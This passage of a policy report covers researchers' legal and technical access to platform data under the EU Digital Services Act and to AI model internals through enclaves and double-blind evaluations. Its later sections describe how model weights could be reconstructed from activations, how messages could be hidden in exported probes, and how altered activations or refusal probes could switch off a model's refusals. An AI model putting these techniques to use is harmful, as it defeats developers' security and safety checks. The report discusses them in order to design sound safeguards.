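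They do accept one of the companies' arguments, that people could misuse research access for surveillance or organised harassment. The Cambridge Analytica case had shown that an academic affiliation does not guarantee good conduct. Vetting and secure enclaves address this risk directly, whereas a high price mainly excludes people who cannot pay it.

### The Meta Content Library

Meta's Content Library, launched in 2023, lets researchers search public posts on Facebook and Instagram and see each post's view count. The Inter-university Consortium for Political and Social Research (ICPSR), a data archive at the University of Michigan with long experience of confidential survey data, checks applications against the eligibility rules. Approved researchers who want to run their own code work in a secure enclave provided by ICPSR or Meta, instead of downloading posts in bulk as they could from Twitter.

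A university archive vets applicants to the Meta Content Library, which removes a conflict of interest because Meta can't quietly turn away a critic. But Meta still chooses which accounts and details the library includes, and it could close the library as it closed CrowdTangle. Access is also narrower than it was with CrowdTangle, since applicants must belong to a university or a non-profit research organisation. This excludes most of the newsrooms that had relied on CrowdTangle.

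Applying takes more work too. In November 2025 Scott and Seiling counted 53 questions on Meta's form, including one about the applicant's date of birth, compared with 11 required fields on X's. A long form is a minor burden for someone planning a three-year project, but a larger one for a researcher who wants to compare five platforms and has to complete a different form for each.

In a March 2026 version of their paper, Burnat and Davidson rate Meta's access for independent researchers as "medium", the same as Reddit's and higher than X's and TikTok's, but their evidence stops at the end of 2024. They credit Meta with charging no direct fee and having a more formal application process than the others. They found that none of the four platforms let researchers measure how much its algorithms had amplified a post.

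Researchers could test the completeness of Meta's library by collecting public posts themselves and comparing the two sets. Scott and Seiling report that such comparisons have often found missing or inaccurate data in what platforms supply. But Meta's terms of service, like those of X, YouTube and TikTok, forbid automated collection even for research in the public interest, so a researcher who checks Meta's data this way risks a lawsuit or the loss of access. *Building Capacity for Data Access, Analysis + Accountability* (Scott, Stockmann and colleagues, 2025) reports that some platforms have already threatened legal action over such research. It describes voluntary access as the norm in the US, where repeated attempts to pass a law requiring access have failed.

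## Access to platform data by law under the EU Digital Services Act

European Union law now requires the largest online platforms and search engines to give data to researchers who study "systemic risks". The requirement is in Article 40 of the Digital Services Act (DSA), which the EU adopted in 2022. The European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency's *FAQs* (2025) list these risks, which include the spread of illegal content and harm to elections, public health, children, mental well-being and fundamental rights. The Act puts its strictest duties, including this one, on services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. The European Commission decides which services belong in this group, a step called designation, and had designated 28 by the end of August 2026.

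### Two rights of access

Paragraph 12 of Article 40 covers data that people can already see on a service, such as public posts. This right lets researchers obtain such data in bulk and, where technically possible, in real time. Paragraph 4 covers data that only the company can see, such as which posts it showed to which users. To get this data, a researcher must become a vetted researcher, meaning that a national regulator has approved her for a particular project. The table compares the two rights, using the text of Article 40 in Prighter's *Data access and scrutiny*.

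| | Public data (paragraph 12) | Non-public data (paragraph 4) |
|---|---|---|
| Who may apply | Researchers, including those at non-profit bodies and associations | Researchers affiliated to a research organisation |
| Who receives the application | The platform | A national regulator |
| Permitted purpose | Studying systemic risks in the EU | Studying those risks, or how well the platform's measures against them work |
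| Duty to publish results free of charge | No | Yes |

Under both paragraphs, researchers must be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, keep the data secure and ask only for what the project needs.

More people can use the right to public data, but they have to deal directly with the company they want to study. The Weizenbaum Institute, a German research centre, reported that in the first year researchers met inconsistent application forms, platforms that stalled and poor-quality data. A researcher who is refused can complain to a regulator or to the Commission. The Commission uses complaints to look for a pattern of breaches and doesn't rule on single cases, so a complaint may help later applicants more than the researcher who made it.

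Paragraph 4 takes the decision away from the company. This is its main advance on Facebook's voluntary programmes.

### AlgorithmWatch's request for Google data

The right to non-public data started late because the Commission first had to set out the procedure in a delegated act, a detailed regulation made under powers in the main law. AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit group that investigates automated systems, applied on 17 February 2024, the day the right was supposed to begin. It wanted data on the use of chatbots before the European Parliament elections that June. The Commission adopted the delegated act in July 2025, and it took effect on 29 October, 16 months after the elections.

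That week AlgorithmWatch applied again, this time for data about Google's AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries above ordinary search results. AlgorithmWatch's *Are Google AI Overviews killing media pluralism?* explains that the group wants to know how many people still visit websites after a search and how many read the summary and stay on Google. If most of them stay, news sites could lose the visitors who pay for their journalism. Only Google has data on how many searches end without a visit to any website, because publishers can count only their own visitors.

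The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2050* (2025) sets the conditions for such an application. Each researcher has to prove affiliation with a research organisation, declare independence from relevant commercial interests and promise to make the results available free of charge. The team has to name each funder and give the amount and duration of the grant. It also has to describe the data, explain why the project needs them and for how long, identify the risks to privacy and security, and explain how it will reduce them. If the same data are available elsewhere, the team has to explain why that source isn't good enough.

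AlgorithmWatch isn't a university, so it may first have to show that it counts as a research organisation. *Unpacking the EU’s Digital Services Act Delegated Regulation on Data Access* (van de Kerkhof, 2025) points out that the Act takes its definition of a research organisation from EU copyright law. That definition has no geographical limit, so a university in Brazil or the United States can apply too. Van de Kerkhof worries that where universities are under political pressure, for example in Russia, governments might use the data for their own ends. The US National Institutes of Health responded to a similar concern by barring institutions in six countries. The delegated act only suggests that a regulator may take longer over an application that could threaten the EU's security, and doesn't specify how much weight to give such a threat.

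Applicants also have to describe data they have never seen. Platforms must publish catalogues of the data they hold, which van de Kerkhof compares to a restaurant menu. Researchers may request data that isn't in the catalogue, but they have to guess that the platform has it.

### The regulator's decision

Every EU country has a regulator for the Act, called a Digital Services Coordinator. AlgorithmWatch sent its request to the German one, which makes an initial assessment. The regulator in the country where the platform has its European base makes the final decision. For Google and most of the large social networks, that is Ireland's Coimisiún na Meán.

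Coimisiún na Meán, the Irish regulator, expects many applications, so its *Vetted Researcher Data Access* encourages researchers in the EU to apply through their own national regulator. Coimisiún na Meán accepts documents only in English or Irish. Applying through national regulators spreads the early work across 27 countries, but Coimisiún na Meán still makes most of the final decisions. A researcher who wants to compare five platforms needs five applications, and each approval covers only the project described in that application.

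The Irish regulator has 80 working days from submission, or about 112 calendar days, to decide on an application. That is between the US limit for applications to one statistical agency and the limit for applications to several. The regulator may consult data protection authorities or independent experts, and can extend the deadline if it gives reasons and a new date. It must explain any rejection.

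If the regulator approves the application, it sends the platform a "reasoned request", a formal demand that specifies the data, the method of access, and the dates on which access begins and ends. It also publishes an overview of the request, so other researchers can see what a regulator considers reasonable and ask for something similar.

### Objections and mediation

A platform can ask the regulator to change the request on two grounds. It can argue that it doesn't have the data, perhaps because they are encrypted or never existed. Or it can argue that sharing them would seriously weaken the security of its service or the protection of confidential information, especially trade secrets. In either case it has to propose another way to meet the request.

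Commercial interests alone don't justify refusing access, but they can justify stricter conditions. For example, Google might argue that disclosing exact click figures would help its competitors. The regulator would consider how likely and serious that harm was, and whether the planned safeguards already prevented it. It could then require researchers to analyse the figures in a secure enclave instead of receiving a copy.

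If the platform disagrees with the regulator's answer, it can propose mediation. The regulator may decline, the platform pays all the costs, and the regulator's decision stands if the talks fail. These terms somewhat discourage platforms from using mediation just to gain time, though the costs would be minor for a large company. The parties can also go to court at any stage.

| Step | Time allowed |
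|---|---|
| Regulator assesses the application | 80 working days, or longer with reasons |
| Platform asks for changes | 15 days |
| Regulator decides on the changes | 15 days |
| Platform proposes mediation | 5 working days |
| Both sides choose a mediator and begin | 20 working days |
| Mediation | Up to 40 working days |

Van de Kerkhof puts the maximum length of the process at 150 working days, excluding extensions. His total omits the 25 working days for proposing mediation and choosing a mediator, and it treats the two 15-day periods as working days, although the Act refers only to "days". If the 25 days are added and the two periods are counted in calendar days, the process takes up to 145 working days plus 30 calendar days, or a little over 33 weeks, not counting public holidays or the time the platform then needs to deliver the data. A researcher on a one-year contract might have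 four months left to do the work.

If a platform objects that the requested data don't exist, a researcher will find that hard to challenge, since the platform's catalogue need not be complete. Van de Kerkhof thinks the regulator can do little to check the claim either. The regulator can separately demand data when it monitors whether a platform obeys the Act, and it could in principle use that power to investigate a false denial, but it would need staff who understand the platform's systems well enough to know what to look for.

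### How researchers receive the data

The regulator also chooses how the platform provides access. For less sensitive data, the platform may send the researchers a copy or open an API. For sensitive data, the regulator can require a secure enclave. The enclave's operator must give each researcher a separate identity, keep logs, prevent unauthorised copying and supply enough computing power for the project. The delegated act doesn't set out a procedure for checking results before they leave the enclave, the control UK Biobank most needed.

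If the platform runs the enclave itself, it doesn't have to hand sensitive data to another organisation, but it could also use the logs that protect the data to see which questions its critics are asking. A third party can run the enclave instead, which would be better for a hostile investigation. Researchers can suggest an arrangement in their application, but van de Kerkhof notes that they have no formal role in the discussion that follows between the regulator and the platform.

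Once access begins, the platform must give researchers the documentation they need to understand the data. It may not restrict standard analytical tools or require researchers to delete data unless the regulator's request allows this. These terms would have helped the academics in Facebook's 2020 election study, who relied on the company's staff to explain the data. But the delegated act covers only access to data, so it gives researchers no right to run experiments on the platform like those in the election study.

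### Applications and approvals in 2026

The European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026) reports 49 applications for data access by 19 May 2026, less than seven months after the rules took effect. At that rate, the EU would receive about 90 a year. The US statistical agencies received more than three times that number in 2025, even though several had paused reviews. Most of the European applicants wanted social media data, and their research topics included illegal content, advertising transparency and AI features.

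PPC Land's *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users* (2026) reports that researchers withdrew six of the eight applications that the German regulator had received by the end of 2025. Some may have given up, while others may have planned to submit a better version.

In mid-September 2026, Katrin Weller of GESIS, a German social-science institute, told a conference in Hamburg that regulators had not yet approved a single application for non-public data. Bruns (2026) published notes on her talk in *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act*. The normal time limit of eighty working days, counted from 19 May, ended around 10 September. If Weller was right, each of the 49 applications had been refused or withdrawn, or had passed that limit.

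Her account suggests several reasons. Regulators ask applicants several rounds of questions before considering approval. Applicants need a data management plan, an assessment of the risks to privacy, and security that meets international standards. The platforms' catalogues, which should make applications easier to write, were still "underdeveloped and highly superficial". Some delay was likely in a new system whose first decisions will become precedents, but that doesn't help a researcher whose grant has run out. Nobody appears to have announced an approval by early December 2026.

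However, Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) wrote on 4 September, in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, that AlgorithmWatch was "already using its Article 40(4) vetted-researcher access" to study Google. This is probably a mistake, because AlgorithmWatch describes only the request it sent to the German regulator, and Weller's statement came almost two weeks after the article. The Irish regulator's 80 working days for that request would have ended around the end of February 2026.

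### The fine on X and other enforcement

The Commission has done more to enforce the right to public data. In July 2024 it preliminarily found that X was failing to give researchers access to such data. On 5 December 2025 it fined the company €120 million, in its first decision that a company had broken the Act. The fine also covered failures in X's public archive of advertisements and other breaches, so it doesn't show how much a company would pay for refusing researchers alone.

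Other cases have ended differently or are still open. In June 2025 the Commission accepted binding commitments from AliExpress, a Chinese shopping site, that included access to public data for researchers. In October 2025 it reached preliminary findings that Meta and TikTok had not given researchers adequate access to public data. Companies can respond to preliminary findings before any final decision, for which the Act sets no deadline. In X's case, the final decision came 17 months after the preliminary findings.

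These cases show that refusing researchers can now cost a company money, as it never could under Facebook's partnership with Social Science One. They don't yet show how the Commission would enforce a reasoned request for non-public data, because no regulator appears to have sent one. Fines can reach 6% of a company's worldwide annual revenue, but a fine below that maximum might still cost a very profitable company less than releasing data that supported a lawsuit.

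### When ChatGPT's duties begin

Before August 2026, the Act applied to some AI products through the services that contain them, such as AI Overviews in Google Search and the chatbot Grok in X. The Commission opened an investigation into Grok in January 2026. On 31 August 2026 it designated ChatGPT itself as a very large online search engine, the first chatbot in that category.

The European Commission's press release, *Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox Under Digital Services Act*, says OpenAI has to comply "by January 2027", four months after the Commission notifies the company. PPC Land's date, the end of December, is consistent with this. Three other reports gave the end of November: MLex's *ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox receive designations under EU’s DSA* (2026), Euronews' *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules* (2026) and Stanciuc's *ChatGPT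 becomes the first AI chatbot designated under the DSA* (2026). But Euronews and Stanciuc also reported that OpenAI had four months, which would run from 31 August to the end of December.

The November date may come from an early version of the press release. PPC Land described a version that named Ireland as the supervisor of Reddit, which the Commission designated on the same day. The current version names the Netherlands, so the Commission seems to have made at least one correction.

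Researchers therefore can't yet use Article 40 to obtain data from OpenAI. If a researcher applied on 4 January 2027 and the Irish regulator took its full 80 working days, the request would reach OpenAI around the end of April. If OpenAI then raised every possible objection and mediation took as long as the rules allow, the dispute could last until late August.

### Whether the designation covers conversations

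ChatGPT can search the web or answer from what its model learned in training. The Commission calls it a "hybrid service" that qualifies as a search engine. Drawing on Politico's reporting, Stan (2026) suggests in *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform* that the Act would probably apply when a user asks ChatGPT to name the candidates in a local election, but perhaps not when the user then discusses whom to vote for.

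Several facts support this narrow reading. OpenAI declared 159.1 million monthly users of its search function and, according to PYMNTS, confirmed to Euractiv that its EU figures exclude other uses. The Commission has also designated parts of services before. It designated WhatsApp for its Channels feature, which broadcasts to followers, and Snapchat for its social network, excluding private messages.

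In Tech Policy Press' *EU Weighs Regulating OpenAI’s ChatGPT Under the DSA. What Does That Mean?*, published before the designation, a critic named Barata objected that only some of ChatGPT's features were strictly search. He wanted the law to distinguish tools that help people search from tools that write elaborate answers, even if they start with a search.

The case for a broader reading starts with the Act's definition of a search engine as a service that lets users search, in principle, all websites and can return results "in any format" (Pinsent Masons, *ChatGPT designated as ‘very large online search engine’ in the EU*). Mast (2026), in *Neue EU-Regulierung für ChatGPT wirft Fragen auf*, uses this wording to defend the Commission's decision to classify ChatGPT as a search engine, since an answer in prose is also a format.

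OpenAI has to assess the risks from its search service and from "related systems", and Vermeulen and Lemoine argue that the chat function may be one of these. In its press release, the Commission also claims the power to investigate "any related system". Vermeulen and Lemoine add that the designation doesn't appear to separate ChatGPT's functions, and they compare it with Snapchat's. But the Snapchat example supports the opposite view, because the Commission left messaging out of that designation.

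The argument about related systems is strongest where search and conversation can't be separated. If the same model decides what to look up, chooses which sources to cite and writes the answer, researchers can't properly assess the search function without examining the model's behaviour. The argument is weaker for conversations that never use the web. A teenager may discuss self-harm with ChatGPT for an hour without any search taking place, and researchers who study mental well-being would probably want those conversations most.

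When Mast commented on 2 September, the Commission had published only the short press release, not the decision. Until the full text or a court ruling settles the question, a researcher would be wise to base an access application on answers that used a web search.

The choice of category also affected OpenAI's liability. Stan argues that if the Commission had classified ChatGPT as a platform, OpenAI might have claimed the legal protection that platforms have for material their users post. That would have treated text the model generated as if users had posted it.

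The right to public data will probably yield little from ChatGPT. Vermeulen and Lemoine note that the right covers whatever anyone can see on the service's interface. That includes billions of posts on a social network, but ChatGPT normally writes each answer for one person, so most of its output is never public.

### Whether "data" could include model internals

Annabell (2026) observes in *Regulating a floating signifier* that neither the Act nor the delegated act defines "data", and finds that platforms use this gap to reduce "data" to anonymous totals in datasets they have defined in advance. The rules don't require such a narrow meaning. The delegated act's examples include each user's history of what they saw, the results of tests on new features, and data on automated moderation systems, including logs of changes to those systems. Under the delegated act, the kinds of data researchers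 can request may also change over time.

On a broad reading, this could include much of the information about a model. The law firm Freshfields says the scope of Article 40 is intentionally broad and thinks it may include datasets used to train and assess algorithms, as well as technical documentation. Vermeulen and Lemoine argue that OpenAI's risk assessment should examine the model's design, from its training data to the way it ranks its output. Platforms' catalogues are supposed to include data about the risks the platforms identify. If OpenAI's assessment found that the choice of training data made election answers less reliable, a researcher would have a good argument for access to data about that choice.

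The main objection is that the Act covers algorithms most explicitly where it gives powers to regulators. Article 40(3) lets them require a company to explain the design, logic and testing of its algorithms. *DSA Recital 96*, part of the Act's introductory text, also lists "training data and algorithms" among the things regulators may demand where appropriate. It discusses researchers only afterwards, in a separate sentence about the value of their work. OpenAI could argue that if lawmakers had wanted researchers to have the same access, they would have given it to them.

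A researcher could answer that the recital treats training data and algorithms as examples of "data", the same word that paragraph 4 uses for what researchers can access. That is a reasonable argument for requesting training data or technical documents. But Van de Kerkhof considers it unclear whether researchers can obtain even internal policy documents, which are far less sensitive than a model.

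Weights and activations raise further difficulties. OpenAI certainly holds the file of weights, so it couldn't claim that they don't exist, but it could make a very strong security objection to sharing them. A regulator could respond by requiring an enclave, but it would have to be confident that nobody could take the weights out.

A model produces activations only while it processes text, and OpenAI might not store them. A researcher who asked for them would be asking OpenAI to run the model and record new activations. A right of access to data probably doesn't cover that, and is even less likely to cover experiments that alter the activations to see what changes.

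The researcher would also have to show that the project needed access to the model's internals. Records of the sources ChatGPT cited would be enough to find out whether it favours certain newspapers. A better case for access might be a study of whether the model internally represents a user as probably a child but answers as if to an adult, because this concerns a risk named in the Act and the replies alone might not reveal it.

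Mast hopes that the two EU laws will complement each other, with the AI Act covering risks from the model and the DSA also covering the service as people use it. If regulators divide the work this way, vetted researchers could expect usage records and test results from OpenAI, but would have to seek access to the model's internals under the AI Act. The code of practice under that Act provides such access for evaluators the developer brings in, but gives academics no right to apply for it.

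## Which safeguards carry over to AI model internals

Suppose a psychologist at a European university suspects that a closed chatbot model registers when a user is probably a child but still answers as if to an adult. The replies alone can't settle this, so she needs the model's activations. She would struggle to get them. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) reported in January that outside evaluators rarely, if ever, received access to model internals, and OpenAI's autumn pilot admits only groups that the company chose. Her project is still a concrete case for judging how well safeguards from other fields would work for model internals.

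Her team writes 20,000 conversations of 500 tokens each, or 10 million tokens in total. Half are in the style of children and half in the style of adults. She plans to run them through the model, record the activations and train a linear probe to tell the two groups apart. Such a probe multiplies each activation by a learned number and adds up the results. She will then alter the activations that the probe relies on and see whether the model's answers change. This example assumes that the model has a trillion parameters and 100 layers, that each layer produces 16,384 numbers per token (its width), and that each number takes up two bytes.

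### Vetting people and projects

The Census Bureau's background checks would need few changes. The custodian of a frontier model would also want to know about a researcher's ties to rival developers or foreign governments, and how well her university protects its computers. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) recommends screening evaluators' staff and assessing the evaluators' security before access begins. The report is based on workshops that the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, held with developers, evaluators and security specialists. Google supported the project.

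Vetting does little once a researcher has a copy of the model. In February 2023 Meta gave approved outside researchers its LLaMA model, and its full weights then appeared on BitTorrent, a public file-sharing network. At UK Biobank, people it had never vetted reportedly took data using colleagues' accounts. A custodian therefore also has to limit what an approved account can take away.

Vetting the project is harder than vetting the person, because the developer has an interest in the findings. In *External researcher access to closed foundation models*, Harrington and Vermeulen (2024) examined the programmes of six developers, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and found that the developers could favour research that suited their own priorities or posed less of a threat to their business. OpenAI did not reply to unsuccessful applicants. Anthropic offered ten researchers access through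 the National AI Research Resource, but only for projects related to climate change, and it excluded research on its own model, Claude, so the psychologist's study would not have qualified.

Harrington and Vermeulen proposed an independent programme that would vet researchers, distribute subsidised API access and authorise deeper access, for example through a research API or a system that runs researchers' queries. An existing public body, such as the US National Science Foundation or the EU's AI Office, could host it. They took Article 40(4) of the EU's Digital Services Act as a model because it lets a company object on only two grounds. They thought legislation might be necessary, since developers had been reluctant to give even the UK's AI Safety Institute access to models before release.

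*Researcher Access to Social Media Data* (Morten, Nicholas and Viljoen, 2024) draws lessons for social media from clinical trials, in which companies' data contain both patients' records and alleged trade secrets. US law gradually came to require companies to share some of these data. The National Institutes of Health and the Food and Drug Administration organise the data, fund research and enforce the rules. The article concludes that research on secret data has unpredictable benefits, that a law achieves little without institutions to carry it out, and that different kinds of data need different rules.

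The Census Bureau requires research that uses its data to benefit the Bureau. If nobody can predict which research will prove useful, an AI developer shouldn't be able to set a similar rule for access to its models. It could use the rule to reject any study that didn't help its business.

The psychologist's application should therefore go to a public body, and the developer should be able to object only on security grounds. But almost any access to internals carries some security risk, so the developer could object to almost any application. The EU's rules partly deal with this by requiring a company that objects to propose another way to meet the request. The developer might offer to run the psychologist's study on its own machines and release only the probe.

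An independent decision-maker also needs enough expert staff. The EU's slow start on researcher access to non-public platform data shows that having a law and regulators doesn't guarantee it.

### Portable credentials

If the psychologist wants to compare models from three developers, she shouldn't have to prove her identity and training three times. The Passports used for genomic data could carry that proof with little technical change. But the AI field has no agreed definition of a qualified researcher for a Passport to certify. In May 2026, Hurel and colleagues found no shared international standard for giving outsiders access to frontier models.

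Harrington and Vermeulen report a proposal to give each of several organisations an API key. Each organisation would decide which researchers in its network could use its key, and would be responsible for any misuse. This would spread the work of vetting, but a shared key makes it harder to tell who did what, so individual credentials would be safer.

A credential that works everywhere is also more useful to a thief. In August 2025 Google reported that attackers had stolen login tokens from Drift, a chatbot that companies had connected to their Salesforce customer databases. The attackers used the tokens to copy large amounts of data. Hurel and colleagues recommend physical security keys and credentials that expire automatically. A Passport for model internals should also prove only who the researcher is. Opening any model should require separate approval for the project, so that a stolen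 Passport isn't enough to get in.

### Enclaves

Enclaves suit model internals well because researchers can experiment on a model without holding its weights. Users of the National Deep Inference Fabric already do this with open models. A developer of closed models could run a similar service on its own servers if it kept the weights and raw activations there.

The psychologist might not want to use the developer's servers, however, because she too has information to protect. If the developer could read her test conversations, it could train the next version of the model to handle them well, which would make her results useless as a check on that version.

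PySyft, free software from the non-profit OpenMined, gives a researcher invented data in the same format as the real data. She uses it to write her analysis code, then sends the code to the data owner for review. If the owner approves, the software runs the code on the real data and returns only the results.

In 2023 OpenMined tried this with the French video platform Dailymotion, as part of the Christchurch Call, an international initiative against extremist content. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (Beers and Toner, 2025) reports that outside researchers found, without seeing the data, that Dailymotion's algorithm did not give extra promotion to highly suggestive videos. The arrangement avoided a long legal review, but Dailymotion could have refused to let the researchers ask the question. EleutherAI, an AI research group, has also worked with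 OpenMined to show that outsiders can use the software to examine a non-public training dataset.

### Keeping both the model and the test secret

The Dailymotion pilot protected the owner's data but not the researchers' code or questions. In 2024 OpenMined, Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute) tested confidential computing as a way to protect both sides. With this method, a processor encrypts everything in its memory so that even the company running the machine can't read it.

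In *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues describe a small test that used public stand-ins, the old open model GPT-2 and five rows of a biology dataset. With everyone on one call, the process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds. Computing took only 1 minute and 11 seconds of that, and people spent the rest agreeing on what to run, although nothing in the test was secret. The evaluator could also see the model's full design, which a developer would want to hide.

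In August 2026 Google used the method on one of its own closed models, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) tested the model on unpublished safety prompts from MLCommons, which develops benchmarks. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran a separate test with its own prompts. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) reports that the evaluators could not see the weights and Google could not see the prompts. According to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), only AVERI decrypted and graded the answers in its test.

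The method, as set out by Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, has these steps:

1. One side rents a machine with a protected processor. It can switch the machine off, but has no other special power over it.
2. The processor produces a signed fingerprint of the software it is running. The signature depends on a secret number that the manufacturer built into the chip, so the cloud company can't forge it.
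3. Each side compares the fingerprint with the one it expects. Most of the software is public, so anyone can rebuild it and work out what the fingerprint should be.
4. Each side uploads its code and its secret material. The machine runs the code only if both sides approve.
5. Either side may hide part of its code, but the hidden part can use only operations from an agreed list, none of which can send data out.
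6. The evaluator receives the results and the machine shuts down.

Training a linear probe takes only ordinary arithmetic, so the psychologist could probably hide her method and still convince the developer that her code could not send the weights elsewhere. The encryption would slow the work by less than 5%.

These guarantees hold only if the cloud company and the chip manufacturer don't work together to break them. In the 2026 pilot, the cloud company also owned the model, so it had an interest in the results. A developer's critics would have more reason to trust the method if a company other than the developer ran the machines.

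The psychologist's model is also much too large for one such machine. The pilot used a single NVIDIA H100, a processor that usually has 80 gigabytes of memory. A trillion-parameter model needs at least 25 H100s just to hold its weights. The 2024 team warned that splitting a model across many protected processors could leak information, for example through the timing of messages between them.

Beers and Toner concluded in 2025 that owners could no longer use privacy, security and intellectual property as "conclusive excuses" for refusing researchers. A test with GPT-2 and five rows of data was weak evidence for such a broad conclusion. The 2026 pilot provides better evidence for tests of a model's answers, but not yet for studies of its activations. Beers and Toner also acknowledged that owners in the pilots up to then had kept the right to refuse any question, and they wanted legislation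 as a backstop.

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation agreed in March 2026 to work with OpenMined on such methods. The work will inform voluntary standards, according to NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* (2026).

Confidential computing also makes output checking harder. In AVERI's test, Google did not need to see the output. If the psychologist takes away numbers calculated from activations, the developer will want to know that they don't contain stolen weights. But inspecting them could show the developer what she is studying. An independent checker could inspect them instead, or both sides could approve a checking program that runs on the protected machine.

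### Output checking and export limits

The psychologist's recordings would be far larger than the model:

10,000,000 tokens × 100 layers × 16,384 numbers × 2 bytes ≈ 33 terabytes.

She doesn't need all of this, and the things she might want to take away differ enormously in size.

| File | Size | Share of the size of the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Activations for every token and layer | 33 terabytes | 16 times |
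| The model's weights | 2 terabytes | Same |
| Activations for every token in one layer | 328 gigabytes | About a sixth |
| Activations for the last token of each conversation in one layer | 655 megabytes | About 1/3,000 |
| A linear probe for one layer | 33 kilobytes | About 1/61,000,000 |

Suppose the custodian lets each project export 100 megabytes in total. A researcher could take out 3,000 probes, but not even one layer's activations for the last token of each conversation. Copying the weights would take the full allowances of 20,000 projects, or 5,000 if each weight were compressed to half a byte. A size limit would therefore strongly protect against theft of the whole model, as long as researchers could do their analysis inside the enclave.

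The limit would also prevent a less direct kind of theft. Charnock and colleagues warn that activations and gradients can help an outsider reconstruct a model's parameters. Many steps in a model multiply a list of numbers x by a matrix of weights W to give a new list y:

y = Wx.

If the psychologist can record x and y for 16,384 sufficiently different inputs, she can solve these equations for W. Her 10 million tokens are about 600 times as many as she needs. But W has 16,384 rows and columns and takes up 537 megabytes, so it would exceed her export allowance however she obtained it.

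A small file can still contain something sensitive. Each row of that matrix has 16,384 numbers, as many as her probe, so a checker can't tell one from the other by size or format. A 33-kilobyte file could also hold about 5,000 words of text, enough for passwords, details of how the developer trained the model, or dangerous instructions from a version without safeguards. Even a real probe could hide a message of about 4,000 characters in the last two bits of each number, probably with little effect on the probe's accuracy.

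A probe may also be sensitive because of what it detects. The psychologist's probe detects children, so a company that could read the model's activations might use it to target young users with advertising. A probe that detects when a model is about to refuse a request could help someone with stolen weights find and suppress the refusals. The number of entries in any such probe also reveals the model's width, which the developer may consider a trade secret.

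Automatic checks could deal with several of these problems. The enclave could accept only files of a declared type, such as a list of exactly 16,384 numbers. It could then retrain the probe from the approved code and conversations, and release its own copy instead of the researcher's. This would remove any row of weights or message that someone had inserted by hand. It could also test the new copy on conversations it had not used in training, to confirm that the probe does what the researcher says.

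Her team used invented conversations, so the enclave does not need tests for leaks of training data like those that British health researchers run on medical models. It would have to add them if the conversations came from real children.

A person would still need to read the code, because approved code could hide a message in the probe. A person would also need to judge whether a working detector of children is safe to publish. The reviewer should look only for security and privacy risks, as the Census Bureau's reviewers do, and should not be able to block a result because it embarrasses the developer.

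People can't review everything the project produces. After altering the activations, the psychologist will have 20,000 new replies from the model. At one minute each, reading them would take 333 hours, or more than eight working weeks. A more practical rule would let her export counts of suitable and unsuitable replies, along with perhaps 200 replies that a person had read. UK Biobank thought full manual checking too expensive, and most of its researchers' outputs are much easier to judge than a probe.

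The main weakness of all these checks is that they cover only known kinds of leak. Nobody can yet prove that an unfamiliar set of numbers contains no useful information about a model.

### Query budgets

More revealing answers use up more of a user's query budget in a genetic beacon. The nearest equivalent for a model is a limit on exports. The custodian would have to add up exports across all of a researcher's projects, and ideally across all researchers who work together, since several people could each export a piece of the same matrix.

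Nobody has an equally good formula for how much each export should count toward a researcher's limit. A hundred probes from the same layer may reveal little more than ten, or they may together map a part of the model that the developer wants to protect. A limit in megabytes treats both cases the same. The Census Bureau's limits on estimates are rough too, so a board can approve exceptions. A similar board could raise the psychologist's limit if she had a good reason.

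Limiting how many tokens a vetted researcher can process makes less sense. Such a limit could slow distillation, in which a rival trains its own model on another model's answers. OpenAI said in 2025 that the Chinese company DeepSeek might have done this to its models with large numbers of automated queries. But a company that wants to copy a model's answers can buy them through the public API, so a strict limit on vetted researchers would hold back their work without preventing much copying. A limit would matter more for output probabilities and activations, which are more useful for copying and which the public usually can't get in full.

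### Tiered access

Genomic archives set their tiers mainly by how sensitive the data are. For model internals, the tiers should also depend on what a researcher can change and take away. The psychologist's regime might look like this:

| Tier | What researchers can do | What they can take away |
|---|---|---|
| Registered | Send prompts and see output probabilities | Replies and probabilities, within a limit |
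| Approved project | Read activations and alter them temporarily inside an enclave | Tables, small probes and a sample of replies, after checks |
| Supervised | Fine-tune the model or change its weights | Only results that a person has reviewed |

Hurel and colleagues give some support for separating the last two tiers. They rate reading a model's internals as a high risk for theft and accidental exposure. They consider the ability to change internals the riskiest kind of access overall, with a high risk of tampering, bypassed safeguards and harmful use. These ratings rest largely on expert judgement, and the report describes them as indicative.

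Their category for changing internals covers both activations and weights, which is too broad for research. Altering an activation affects only a single run, so the psychologist couldn't leave a hidden fault for other users. But she could switch off the model's refusals during that run and obtain dangerous text, so her work fits the middle tier only if the enclave checks the model's replies before releasing them.

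A developer could announce three tiers but admit nobody to the upper two, or put useful tools in a higher tier than their risk justifies. An independent body should therefore set the tiers, and the developer should have to publish how many people it admits to each. Security staff also need to watch the lowest tier. Hurel and colleagues warn that attackers can use low-risk access to prepare a more serious attack.

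### Allocating computing time

The US Department of Energy awards most of its supercomputer time by scientific competition, but the psychologist needs much less time than a typical winner. A model does roughly two calculations per parameter for each token, so her 10 million tokens would take

2 × 1,000,000,000,000 × 10,000,000 = 2 × 10¹⁹ calculations.

One H100 processor sustaining 400 trillion calculations a second would need about 14 hours for this. The 25 or more processors that hold the model would finish it in little more than half an hour. Repeating it 100 times would use about 1,400 processor-hours, which is too little computing to justify a four-month scientific competition.

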